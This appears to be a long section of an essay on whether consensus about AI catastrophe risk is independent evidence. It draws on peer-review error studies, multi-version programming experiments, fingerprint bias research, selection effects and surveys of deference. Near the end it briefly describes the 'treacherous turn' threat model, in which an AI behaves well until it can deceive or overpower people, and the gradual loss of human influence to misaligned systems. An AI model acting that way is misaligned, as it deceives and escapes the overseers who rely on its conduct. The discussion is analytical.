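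### Independent reasons to expect a mistake

Vavova imagines an experiment to show how an influence can give someone a new reason for doubt. You watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that hidden cues in the video primed half the participants to misread the data, but they can't say which half you were in. You can't reason that because pet therapy works, you must have been in the half that wasn't primed. Anyone might be biased, but you have learned that there is a 50% chance that you were. Vavova disagrees here with Elga, who thinks that learning about an influence on one's standards adds nothing to the sceptic's general worry.

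Her principle is that a person should revise a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. An independent reason can't depend on the belief itself or on the arguments and evidence for it. Setting aside what he believed about the distinction, Cohen considered Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy. Since they led their students to opposite conclusions, one group had gone wrong, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard's. By her principle, he should therefore have become less confident. He could have kept his confidence if he had known, for instance, that Harvard's leading philosopher was far more charismatic than Oxford's, and so more likely to sway students regardless of his arguments.

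To apply this, a researcher has to set aside the AI catastrophe argument and everything she would say in its favour, and ask how well people who learned the subject the way she did tend to judge it. Suppose she could just as easily have started with an author who rejects the argument, and would have thought the two authors equally good guides. If each author's readers nearly always end up agreeing with the one they read, her agreement gives her no reason to favour the author she read, and she should be about 50% confident that he is right.

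Independent evidence about the two groups could change that. Suppose, using invented figures, that on questions about AI with known answers, her author's readers are right 80% of the time and the other author's readers 60% of the time, and that the two groups' mistakes are unrelated. When the groups disagree, the odds that hers is right are 0.8 × 0.4 to 0.2 × 0.6, or 32 to 12, so she could be about 73% confident. Evidence of this kind would entitle her to say that she had been lucky in her teacher, although good performance on questions that already have answers might not carry over to a catastrophe that has never happened.

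The principle is easier to satisfy than a rule requiring the researcher to prove her reliability on independent grounds. Vavova rejects that stricter rule because nobody could satisfy it for all their beliefs at once, so it would lead to general scepticism. To show the difference, she imagines that everything Cohen believes rests on his belief in the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set that belief aside, he would have nothing left to assess himself with, and on her principle he need not revise it.

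That is reasonable for someone with no other grounds for judgment, but it has an awkward result in milder cases. A researcher who learned about AI, probability and how to assess evidence from one author's essays has fewer independent grounds for suspecting a mistake than someone with a broader education. Her narrow education therefore protects her belief from revision, even though it makes a mistake harder for her to find. Schechter's demand for an explanation works better here, because the researcher can ask why that author's teaching should have made her reliable even if she has no specific reason to think it didn't.

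She may also have reason to investigate further before she has reason to change her mind. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief, and argues that it can still be a reason to reexamine the question. Rereading the argument would be a poor way to do that for a researcher taught by its author. She could instead ask someone with different training to mark the first premise they would not accept, then see whether she can defend it without relying on anything she learned from the author.

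## How often do checkers catch errors in work they were given?

Medical journals have measured how well people find mistakes in other people's work. Before publishing a paper, a journal asks peer reviewers, usually researchers in the same field, to look for faults in it. An editor can plant errors in a manuscript and count how many each reviewer reports.

### Errors planted in medical papers

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The reviewers received three papers over several months, each with nine major methodological errors inserted. On average they found 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, so reviewers commonly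 found only one error, or as many as four.

Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to treatments that could favour one of them. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had found this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't recommend rejection. An outsider who hears only from people who accepted a flawed paper is therefore hearing from those who tended to notice the fewest errors.

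An earlier trial at the same journal gave similar results. Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Smith (1997), in *Peer review*, adds that nobody spotted more than five and that 16% spotted none.

Godlee's trial also tested whether knowing who wrote a paper affects how well people check it. Reviewers who received the manuscript without the authors' names found about as many errors as the others did. This is mildly reassuring about researchers who check a famous author's argument. But reviewers of a medical paper are seldom as intellectually indebted to its authors as many AI researchers are to Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

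Baxt and colleagues published another experiment in 1998, in which reviewers received an invented manuscript with deliberate errors. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of them did not realise that its results did not support its conclusions. This mistake resembles the jump in the AI catastrophe case from "power would be useful" to "the system would seize it".

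### From errors found to a detection rate

The formula for a single checker requires the probability that she rejects a flawed argument, which is different from the share of errors she finds. If an argument has one serious flaw, and a reader is as likely to find it as the *BMJ* reviewers were to find a typical planted error in their first paper, her detection rate is about 29%. If she never rejects a sound argument:

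likelihood ratio of agreement = 1 / (1 − 0.29) = 1.4

An outsider who was 83% confident that the argument was sound should then be about 87.5% confident after learning that she accepts it.

A reader may be more likely to reject a bad argument if it has several flaws, because finding one can be enough. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the *BMJ* trial, found that reviewers without training noticed on average only 2.13 of the nine major errors in the second paper, but 76% of them recommended rejecting it. If a reader caught flawed arguments at that rate, the reader's agreement would raise the outsider's confidence from 83% to 95%.

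That second figure is right only if the reviewers would have accepted a sound paper. We can't check this from the trial, because every paper in it was full of errors. If they also reject 40% of sound papers, their agreement raises confidence only to about 93%. If they reject sound and flawed papers alike 76% of the time, their agreement adds nothing.

The 29% may also be too low for a single flaw. Schroter and colleagues point out that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper. But the reviewers knew they were in a study, and some looked harder because they realised that errors had been added to the papers.

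Training helped reviewers at first. Those who had attended a workshop or worked through a training package found about three of the nine errors in the second paper, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. A checklist may help more. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained junior researchers with a structured checking tool were better than journals' usual process at detecting poorly reported trials. Carlsmith's six numbered premises are something like a checklist, but they direct readers to the questions he thought of. Checklists for medical trials draw on long experience of how trials go wrong, and nobody has comparable experience of arguments about AI systems that could overpower humanity.

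### Errors that occurred naturally

In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 readers, half of them medical students, to look for contradictions in the tables and figures of a published article about a heart treatment. The article already contradicted itself in 39 places, so the researchers didn't have to plant errors, which might have been unusually easy or hard to see. The readers found 4.7% of the contradictions they could have found, and 62% of readers found none. Those who spent longer on the task did somewhat better, but the link was weak.

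Many readers had not done what Cole and colleagues asked. When questioned afterwards, only 30% described looking for contradictions in both main tables. Others said they had considered what the results might show, or compared the two groups of patients. A researcher who sincerely remembers examining every premise of the AI catastrophe case may likewise have spent most of the time considering whether its conclusion was believable.

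None of the study's 260 readers noticed that one figure in the article implied a patient had a negative score on a heart failure scale that has no negative scores. If every contradiction had been equally easy to find, the chance of all 260 missing a particular one would have been about one in 250,000. Cole and colleagues had found it through prolonged analysis, though they had missed two other contradictions that their readers caught. Other readers can therefore help even people who have studied a text for a long time, but some errors are so much harder to see than others that even a large number of readers may miss them.

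A typical reader in this study spent about 20 minutes on the article. A researcher may think about the AI catastrophe case for years and discuss it with critics, so researchers could easily do better than these readers. But each contradiction in the article was a plain matter of arithmetic or fact. Many of the errors that matter in the AI catastrophe case would be errors of judgement, such as giving a premise a 40% probability when the evidence supports 10%, and checkers can't find those by recalculating a percentage.

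### Programs written separately

Software engineers have measured how often people who work separately make errors that coincide. In *N-version programming*, several people each write a version of the same program without consulting one another, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. Estimates of the system's reliability usually assumed that the versions would fail independently.

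*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile at a possible threat. The students could consult any reference book but were told not to discuss the project with one another. Before the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

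Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million simulated inputs. They counted a failure if the program crashed or if any of the 241 results it produced for an input differed from those of a heavily tested reference program. They counted a *coincident failure* whenever two or more programs failed on the same input, even if their wrong answers were different.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate across all of them was 0.07%. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on fewer than 200 of the million inputs, but this happened on 1,255. Eight programs failed together on some inputs, which would happen less than once in a billion billion inputs if the failures were independent. A statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

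The students had not copied one another's mistakes. They gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. In many cases where programs failed on the same input, the faults looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, because there was more than one way to mishandle certain difficult inputs.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students blamed the result on poor methods. They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and they cited their own experiment, in which identical faults were rare. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates.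 They added that the experiment Avizienis's group had cited counted faults in the code without testing whether the programs failed together, and that different faults can make programs fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but a later experiment led by NASA gave them good support. Its results were also inconsistent with independent failures. The experiment used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics was on the team. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that, for software that must almost never fail, experiments cannot justify assuming independence, and other arguments are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

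Working separately still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson's reply reports that a majority vote among three programs failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, about 18 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed nearly 500 times less often than a single program. An outsider would have greatly overestimated the vote's failure rate by treating the three programs as one opinion, and greatly underestimated it by treating them as fully independent.

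### What the programs suggest about readers

The students wrote their programs from scratch and had no finished program to check. Readers who re-derive the AI catastrophe case have more in common than the students did, because they share the author's steps and examples as well as the question. This is some reason to expect their mistakes to coincide more often. The students' shared mistakes are also some evidence that even people who produced the argument from scratch would not be fully independent.

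Knight and Leveson's way of counting failures suits arguments well. Two programs that both fail can still give different outputs, so an engineer may notice that something is wrong. But two readers who wrongly accept an argument give the same verdict, even if one missed a false premise and the other a bad inference. Someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell that the readers made different mistakes.

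When similar people check a piece of work repeatedly, they tend to remove the mistakes that only some of them make, so a larger proportion of the remaining mistakes will be ones they have in common. The UCLA experiment may show this pattern. Its programmers removed 82 faults before their programs were accepted, including one identical pair. Testing and inspection later uncovered 11 more, including another identical pair. These numbers are far too small to establish a rate.

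The size of the effect does not carry over to arguments about AI risk. The students' programs were right more than 99% of the time, and their shared failures were concentrated on a few difficult inputs. We have no reason to think readers judge arguments about the future nearly as accurately, or that hard cases are as rare. The experiment also could not detect an error shared by all 27 programs and the reference program. Researchers who all took a mistaken framing of AI risk from the same texts would share an error of this kind.

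### Checking when the answer is known

Someone who re-derives an argument already knows its conclusion, and often knows that respected people accept it. In peer review, a paper's conclusion can affect how reviewers judge its reasoning. *Emerging trends in peer review* describes two experiments, by Mahoney and by Emerson and colleagues, in which reviewers preferred papers with positive results to papers with identical methods but negative or mixed results. Emerson's reviewers also found more errors in the version that reported no effect.

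Fingerprint examiners face this problem routinely, because a second examiner often verifies a match after learning that a colleague has declared one. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had judged to match in a real case several years before. The examiners did not recognise the prints. The researchers told them, falsely, that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and asked them to ignore this. Only one examiner declared a match again, while three declared a definite non-match and one could not decide.

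The experiment had only five examiners and gave them such a strong hint that it shows context can change an expert's judgement but doesn't measure how often this happens. In a second study that year, Dror and a colleague had six examiners each judge eight pairs from their own past cases. Some pairs came with a misleading detail, such as that the suspect had confessed. Four of the six examiners contradicted themselves at least once, but 42 of the 48 judgements stayed the same. Some of the changes occurred without any misleading detail, so part of the apparent effect of context may be ordinary inconsistency.

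In 2009 the fingerprint examiner Glenn Langenburg and two colleagues gave some examiners conclusions supposedly from an internationally recognised expert. Those examiners gave fewer definite answers and made fewer errors than examiners who received no conclusions. Laypeople in a similar experiment were more easily led to wrong answers. Many researchers were newcomers when they first read the AI catastrophe case, so they probably resembled the laypeople more than the examiners then.

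In the largest of these fingerprint studies, published in 2011, Bradford Ulery and colleagues had 169 examiners each compare about 100 pairs of prints. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same person. Because the examiners had worked separately, the researchers could work out what *blind verification*, a second examination by someone who doesn't know the first verdict, would have caught. It would have caught every false match and most of the wrong exclusions. In the remaining cases, the second examiner would have made the same mistake despite not knowing the first verdict. The study did not compare blind verification with the usual kind, so we can't tell from it how much the blindness contributed.

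Readers can rarely check the AI catastrophe case blind, because most people who open Carlsmith's report already know its conclusion. But they can hide part of the answer from themselves, as Rohin Shah did with Carlsmith's probabilities. An organiser could hide more by asking specialists about one premise at a time without mentioning catastrophe, such as asking economists how strongly firms would want systems that plan. This would reduce the conclusion's influence on their answers, but it would not help find a flaw in how the premises fit together.

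### Judging without an answer key

All these experiments depend on someone knowing the right answer, and the participants had often learned their skills from similar feedback. The programming students received 15 sets of inputs with the correct outputs, so they could see when a program was wrong. Fingerprint examiners can practise on prints whose owners are known. After Cole and colleagues showed readers the contradictions they had missed, only 22% of those who gave an opinion thought the article's conclusion was correct.

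Feedback of this kind is hard to get for the AI catastrophe argument, so researchers may gain years of experience without learning which of their objections were good. Training in other subjects helps with checking logic, and the detection rate of about 30% from peer review is a reasonable first guess at how often a careful reader would notice a particular logical flaw. These experiments provide no usable figure for errors in judgements about how advanced AI systems or governments will behave.

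Researchers could improve on that first guess by planting errors in the argument. They might alter a step in Carlsmith's report so that its conclusion no longer followed, then give that version to half of a group of readers who had never seen the report and the original to the other half. If they chose a passage whose original reasoning both supporters and critics of the case accept, they could measure how often readers catch bad steps and also how often they reject good ones, which the *BMJ* trials could not measure.

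## What does agreement mean if the unconvinced leave early?

Fiona Godlee's team knew how many of the *BMJ* reviewers they approached never replied. Nobody has a similar count for the AI catastrophe argument. An outsider could meet twenty people who studied the argument and accepted it, but would not meet the people who read one chapter, found it far-fetched and stopped.

The economist Philip Trammell explains why this matters in his essay *But Have They Engaged With the Arguments?*, which Noosphere89 (2025) quoted and discussed on the forum LessWrong. His examples of unusual claims are that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money and that Sikhism is true. People who meet such a claim hear a first round of arguments. Those who find the round weak drop out, and the rest stay for a second round, which answers their remaining objections, and so on. Trammell supposes that how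 compelling an argument seems to someone is its true strength plus a random error, so those who stay tend to be people whose errors favoured the claim. After a few rounds, most people who know the arguments well believe the claim, even if most people chosen at random would not believe it after hearing every argument.

### A thousand readers

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people start reading a five-step argument. At each step, 20% of the remaining readers reject the step and leave, for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as a dislike of science fiction. About 328 people finish, and all of them agree because everyone who disagreed has left. The same thing would happen if the argument's conclusion were false, so their unanimity has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is not evidence either way.

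Trammell adds that believers in this situation will feel very secure. Readers left at different steps, and four in five of those who considered any one step accepted it. A believer can truthfully tell each sceptic that most people who considered her objection rejected it, even though two-thirds of the readers had some objection. In one public debate on AI risk, a participant who thinks catastrophe is about as likely as not listed eleven claims that contradict his view, such as that AI will pose no physical threat. He suggested that anyone who disagrees with him must accept at least one of them. If each sceptic accepted exactly one and they divided evenly among the eleven, every believer and ten in eleven sceptics would reject any given sceptic's reason.

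Readers may also be somewhat more likely to reject a flawed argument than a sound one. Suppose 80% accept each step of a sound argument but only 70% accept each step of a flawed one.

| | Sound argument | Flawed argument |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Still reading after step 1 | 800 | 700 |
| After step 3 | 512 | 343 |
| After step 5 | 328 | 168 |
| Share of finishers who agree | 100% | 100% |

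For a reader chosen at random from those who started:

likelihood ratio of acceptance = 0.8⁵ / 0.7⁵ = 0.328 / 0.168 ≈ 1.95

An outsider who was 50% confident that the argument is sound should become 66% confident after learning that this reader accepted it, or 45% confident after learning that the reader did not. If the outsider instead chooses a reader from those who finished, that reader was certain to have accepted the argument, so the outsider should stay at 50%.

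To judge the argument, an outsider therefore needs to know the share of starters it persuaded, not just the number of supporters. Twenty persuaded readers could be left from about 61 people who started a sound argument or about 119 who started a flawed one. The outsider also needs to know what share of starters flawed arguments of similar length and strangeness persuade. Persuading a third is impressive if those arguments persuade a sixth, but not if they also persuade a third.

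People who stop only because they are busy, without reaching a verdict, reduce the share of starters who end up persuaded. But if they are equally common among readers of sound and flawed arguments, the ratio stays at 1.95.

Some people keep thinking about an argument that hasn't convinced them. The speaker in *Will AI end everything?* recalls that someone explained AI risk to her in 2008 and urged her to work on it. She wasn't convinced but said she would think about it, and she was still thinking about it when she gave the talk. When readers like her finish, the finishers' agreement is some evidence that the argument is sound. If half of the unconvinced readers in the example had read to the end anyway, 49% of finishers would accept a sound argument and 29% a flawed one, so a finisher's acceptance would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.7.

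A weak early step makes the problem worse. In a Twitter exchange that Noosphere89 reproduces, 1a3orn points out that a movement with a bad argument near the start will face fewer objections to its later arguments. 1a3orn compares this to advance-fee fraud, in which an implausible opening story drives away everyone except the people most likely to pay, though nobody in the movement has to intend the effect. If 60% of readers left at the first step instead of 20%, half as many would examine the later steps, and those who finished would still all agree. The readers who leave may also be the ones best able to find a later flaw. A specialist in regulation who doubts Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build the systems he describes by 2070, may never reach his fifth, which depends partly on whether people could contain and correct those systems in time.

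### Does the disbelief of non-readers count?

In *Ingroup Deference*, Trammell argues that the doubts of people who left early count as evidence, though believers sometimes dismiss them because those people don't know the arguments. Yudkowsky and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagree about the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Zuckerberg has engaged with the arguments far less, but he still disbelieves despite the testimony of someone who has thought about the problem for decades. Trammell treats that testimony as evidence for the risk and Zuckerberg's disbelief as evidence against it, and he thinks both are stronger the more expert we take Yudkowsky to be. Likewise, Sikh scholars know the arguments about Sikhism best, but they should learn something from most people finding it too implausible to investigate.

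Trammell bases this on a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann. If two people start with the same probabilities, and it is common knowledge between them that both update correctly on evidence, they can't knowingly disagree. They don't need to share all their evidence, because each can learn from the other's opinion. The theorem supports Trammell's point only to the extent that the non-reader has taken the expert's opinion into account. Someone who dismissed that opinion because it sounded like a film plot, or because it was bad for business, might have done the same even if the argument were sound.

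Among the invented readers who start, 20% leave at the first step of a sound argument and 30% at the first step of a flawed one. Learning that a reader left there should lower an outsider's confidence that the argument is sound from 50% to 40%. Learning that a reader left at the fifth step should instead raise it from 50% to 53%, because readers are more likely to get that far if the argument is sound. That result assumes that a flawed argument is a little weaker at every step. If the only flaw were in the fifth step, an exit there should lower the outsider's confidence.

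Trammell thinks insiders can use what they know about how their group reached its unusual beliefs, rather than give everyone's opinion equal weight. The group's beliefs deserve extra weight if its members began with ordinary views and changed them because of research. But if their views were unusual from the start, it makes sense to move towards what people outside the group believe.

He illustrates this with a population in which half the people start out 33% confident of some claim and the other half 50%. One woman does research that has a 10% chance of justifying a 17-point rise in confidence, a 10% chance of justifying an equal fall, and an 80% chance of showing nothing. She ends up at 50%. People who don't know where she started can't tell whether she was a sceptic whose research moved her or an enthusiast whose research found nothing. The second possibility is eight times as likely,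 so they should raise their own confidence by only about 2 points. Someone who knows she started as a sceptic should raise theirs by 17 points.

An outsider should therefore give more weight to a researcher who began by doubting the AI catastrophe case than to one who found it obvious at first sight. But selection affects converts too, because readers who stayed sceptical have probably left and are less likely to give talks about how they thought it through.

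### Which arguments get made?

Even a reader who finishes the argument and judges every step well can consider only the arguments that somebody has produced. In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere worried that no community had put as much effort into finding arguments against AI risk as others had put into finding arguments for it. He told an employee who communicated research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that no equivalent institute paid anyone to argue that MIRI was wrong. If ten good arguments existed on each side, but people had found eight for the risk and only three against it, a perfectly fair reader of everything in print would be too confident of the risk.

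Chomanski and Prunkl (2025) give the worry some support. They observe that scepticism about existential risk from AI has received little rigorous treatment, despite extensive media coverage. They mention the prominent criticism that talk of such risks distracts from present problems. This criticism could be true even if all six of Carlsmith's premises were correct, so it does little to test them.

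The MIRI employee replied in the comments on Sempere's post that every widespread claim faces some selection, which usually means only that a reader must search a little longer for the arguments on the other side. The employee added that people have debated AI risk for decades, and that an imbalance of effort matters less when they are looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. Machine learning researchers also greatly outnumber people who work on AI risk, and they have reasons to argue that their own field is safe. The employee suspected that more effort had gone into the case against AI risk, but that it had been shallower, more like trying to win an office argument than working on the question full-time.

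The point about the thousandth argument is good, but it assumes that earlier searches were thorough. Shallow searches could keep producing the same few objections. Some of the work has gone deeper, though. Thorstad has examined instrumental convergence in detail, and AI Impacts, which has published arguments for the risk, also published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk means existential risk). Insiders do sometimes look for reasons they might be wrong, even if nobody employs them to do only that.

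The employee also argued that MIRI's history doesn't fit the claim that incentives produced its conclusions. Its founders wanted to bring about human-level AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky decided within the first few years that such AI was dangerous, while the people around him were enthusiastic about technology. The institute's first big donor, Peter Thiel, was attracted by its apparent optimism but stopped giving within a few years because he found it too gloomy.

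This is an insider's account, but if accurate, it is fairly good evidence that Yudkowsky did not adopt his view for money or approval. By Trammell's rule, his change of mind also deserves more weight than the same opinion held from the start. The account is much weaker evidence about the people who came later, since they joined an institute already known for its pessimism. The employee acknowledged that incentives had changed in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good. By 2023 its leaders and largest funders were very worried about AI, which gave others financial and social reasons to appear worried too.

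Finally, the employee held that readers can judge the arguments on their merits without estimating how much selection there has been. That is true of arguments they have seen, but they cannot judge an objection that nobody has yet made unless they think of it themselves.

### Did the critics miss the point?

Raemon, a commenter on Noosphere89's post, gave a different reply to Trammell. Raemon had been slow to accept the arguments for AI risk because they were complicated and a clever person might make a false claim sound convincing. Over about four years, Raemon read critics who had engaged with the arguments but didn't seem to understand or address the main points, and so gave their disagreement less weight. Raemon has since seen some critics address most of the real points, but still finds that none of them shows the risk to be small.

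Noosphere89 agreed that poor criticism is some evidence for the arguments, but thought that selection limits how much it shows. The limit is severe if Trammell is right, because people who find a claim implausible seldom spend months studying it. We should therefore expect most criticism to be superficial whether or not the claim is true. The few critics who studied the whole argument are much more informative, and an outsider would want to know how well their objections have withstood replies.

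Supporters are also poor judges of who has understood them. *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening* (Ren and Schaumberg, 2024) reports 11 studies with 3,396 adults, in which speakers consistently rated people who disagreed with them as worse listeners. The researchers held the listening constant or varied it separately, and speakers learned whether the listener agreed only after the conversation. *Disagreement is often mistaken for bad listening* (Young, 2024) describes the first study, in which students gave their views on campus life to an actor trained to listen attentively. The students then read, on a form supposedly filled in by the actor, that the actor had understood them and either strongly agreed or strongly disagreed. In another study, speakers rated reviewers who agreed but had clearly paid little attention above reviewers who had paid attention and disagreed.

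Ren and Schaumberg think the effect arises because speakers believe they are right, and so infer that anyone who remains unconvinced can't have listened properly. Young mentions one study in which speakers did think people who disagreed had listened well. Those listeners expressed respect and interest and explained their disagreement in general terms, but the speakers took this as partial agreement.

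These participants were talking about their own opinions, whereas Raemon had begun with doubts and was reading published criticism of other people's arguments over several years. That should allow a fairer judgement, though it may not remove the bias. The studies show that a supporter's impression is weak evidence of whether a critic of AI risk understands it, not that critics usually do. If a supporter thinks that a critic missed the point in 90% of cases where that is true, and in 50% of cases where the critic understood and disagreed, the supporter's complaint has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8.

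A blind test would be fairer. An organiser could ask critics and supporters to summarise the AI catastrophe case in their own words, remove any sign of whether they accept it, and have people who know the argument well grade the summaries. If critics scored as well as supporters, it would be hard to keep claiming that critics don't understand the case. If they scored much worse, Raemon would have better evidence for that claim than a personal impression.

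### Counting the people who left

Studies that recruit people already working on AI risk can't measure how many unconvinced people left. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, acknowledges a selection bias because everyone interviewed was already at least partly persuaded that AI is an existential risk. Surveys of how familiar AI experts are with the arguments, and forecasts by people outside the field, come closer to measuring this, but neither follows a group of readers from when they start reading the arguments.

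Researchers could measure the selection effect directly by recruiting people who have never encountered the argument. They could let half stop reading whenever they liked, pay the other half to finish, and record everyone's verdict on each premise. If 95% of the voluntary finishers accepted the argument but only 35% of the paid readers did, most of the apparent consensus among finishers would come from selection. Researchers could also plant a flaw in some readers' copies, which would provide the comparison with bad arguments that the outsider lacks. Organisers of introductory AI safety courses could collect rougher data now by asking all participants for their views on the first day and asking those who drop out why they left.

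Sempere's worry needs a different test, because even a reader who finishes can't report on missing arguments. A funder could pay equally able people to spend equal time looking for new considerations on each side, and ask judges from both camps which are new and serious. If the search for objections kept finding good new ones while the search for supporting arguments mostly repeated old ones, people would have neglected the case against.

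## How independent are AI risk researchers in fact?

Nobody has followed a group of AI risk researchers from their first reading to their present opinions, so the evidence about how they came to agree is patchy. The most direct evidence concerns *timelines*, estimates of when AI will reach some advanced level of ability. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that few of the people who quoted timelines had worked them out themselves. If so, people might be treating each other's estimates as separate opinions when they all came from the same ten or so people.

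The figure of ten was only illustrative. Clarke feared that people who kept hearing the same views would become too confident and think they had more or less settled a question that was still open.

A commenter under the post recalls something similar from 2018. More than a dozen people had said that AI would very soon pass a certain threshold, and their reason was that many smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter questioned a couple of those people and traced the claim through others to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. Even so, the repetitions added no evidence beyond his own word, since none of these people could give any other reason for the claim.

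### Whom do people say they rely on?

In October 2022 Clarke asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites where people discuss AI risk, whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Ninety-one people answered. They named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, at least twice as often as anyone else. Cotra had written a report, known as Bio Anchors, that forecasts advanced AI by estimating how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain. The next most often named were Yudkowsky, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

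These researchers' views are less varied than the number of names suggests. When Clarke and a colleague analysed the answers, they put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because the three hold views that depend on similar assumptions or arguments.

Anyone could take part, so the 91 respondents may not resemble forum users in general, let alone AI risk researchers. They may also have exaggerated how much they thought for themselves. One forum user thought they had probably named themselves in the survey, but couldn't remember. They later suspected that their views at the time were really a mix of confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. Clarke acknowledged that respondents had no common standard for how closely someone must examine a view they took from others before it counts as an *independent impression*, meaning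 what a person would believe based on the arguments alone, before adjusting for what others believe.

Even partial reliance on a shared source can leave a group with very few independent opinions. If every respondent made an independent estimate as accurate as Cotra's and then averaged it with hers, half of the error variance in each final answer would come from her estimate, so the correlation between any two respondents' errors would be 0.5. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, all 91 answers would then be about as informative as two independent answers of the same quality. We can't tell from the survey whether the real correlation was close to that high, because Clarke asked for names but not how much weight people gave them.

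Timelines are also only one part of the case for AI catastrophe, and bear mainly on Carlsmith's first premise. Someone could take a date from Cotra and still decide independently whether advanced systems would seek power. There seems to be no comparable survey on the later premises, which are more contested.

Some people who used Cotra's Bio Anchors report checked it and rejected parts of it rather than simply copying its conclusions. In the comments under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, one reader says that her method, applied to abilities AI already had, such as vision, would have overestimated the computing power required by orders of magnitude. The reader had spent a couple of days building a simpler model to fit the past better. Another commenter defends Bio Anchors as the best public model by many measures, but agrees that its estimates of computing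 power are far too high and had already argued this elsewhere.

People's views can also depend on someone they react against. Another commenter describes "anti-deference", in which people in AI safety dismiss experts such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for contradicting the field's usual view. If Marcus says that present methods can't produce human-level AI, some people may become more confident that it is coming soon. Researchers who distrust the same critics would then make the same mistakes whenever those critics are right, even if they shared no favourite author.

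### The arguments changed but the concern remained

In 2019 two researchers pointed out that the field's reasons for concern had been changing. One of them, Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, described the case in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as resting on a sudden jump in one AI system's abilities. Without the jump, it is hard to see how one system could become powerful enough to dominate all the others, and people could correct mistakes by trial and error. Weaker systems would also presumably try to deceive people and fail, which would warn people of a *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

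Christiano and AI Impacts founder Katja Grace had dropped the jump from their arguments. They argued that if people deploy misaligned systems throughout the economy, human values could gradually lose their influence over the future. Others worried about misuse of AI, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people care about. Adamczewski noted that the newer arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's, that the risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale, and that it wasn't always clear which argument motivated whom. One commenter's main reason had little in common with the inherited ones. It was that AI will have a large impact, so it is worth making that impact good.

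Richard Ngo, a newcomer to the field, was struck at a conference on beneficial AI by how much people's reasons for thinking AI safety important varied. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo (2019) counted at least six arguments, any of which a person could believe without believing the others. Several arguments for one conclusion normally make it more likely, but Ngo thought the proliferation was also weak evidence against their quality, since researchers who keep a conclusion while their reasons for it change may be reasoning towards what they want to believe.

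He also gave a reason not to make too much of this. In the 1930s, people could have offered at least four different arguments for worrying about nuclear weapons, some of which would seem silly today. An anti-nuclear movement then might have been as divided about its reasons as AI safety was in 2019, but it would still have been right to worry.

Wei Dai, who had taken part in the early discussions, replied that many of the supposedly new arguments were old ones that people had written up less clearly or emphasised less. Ngo apologised for seeming to accuse the field's founders and listed three possible explanations. Newcomers might have joined because of the original arguments, then rejected them and thought of others; the original proponents might have changed their minds; or only the emphasis might have changed. He considered the first two weak evidence against the importance of AI safety,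 and he doubted that any one explained everything.

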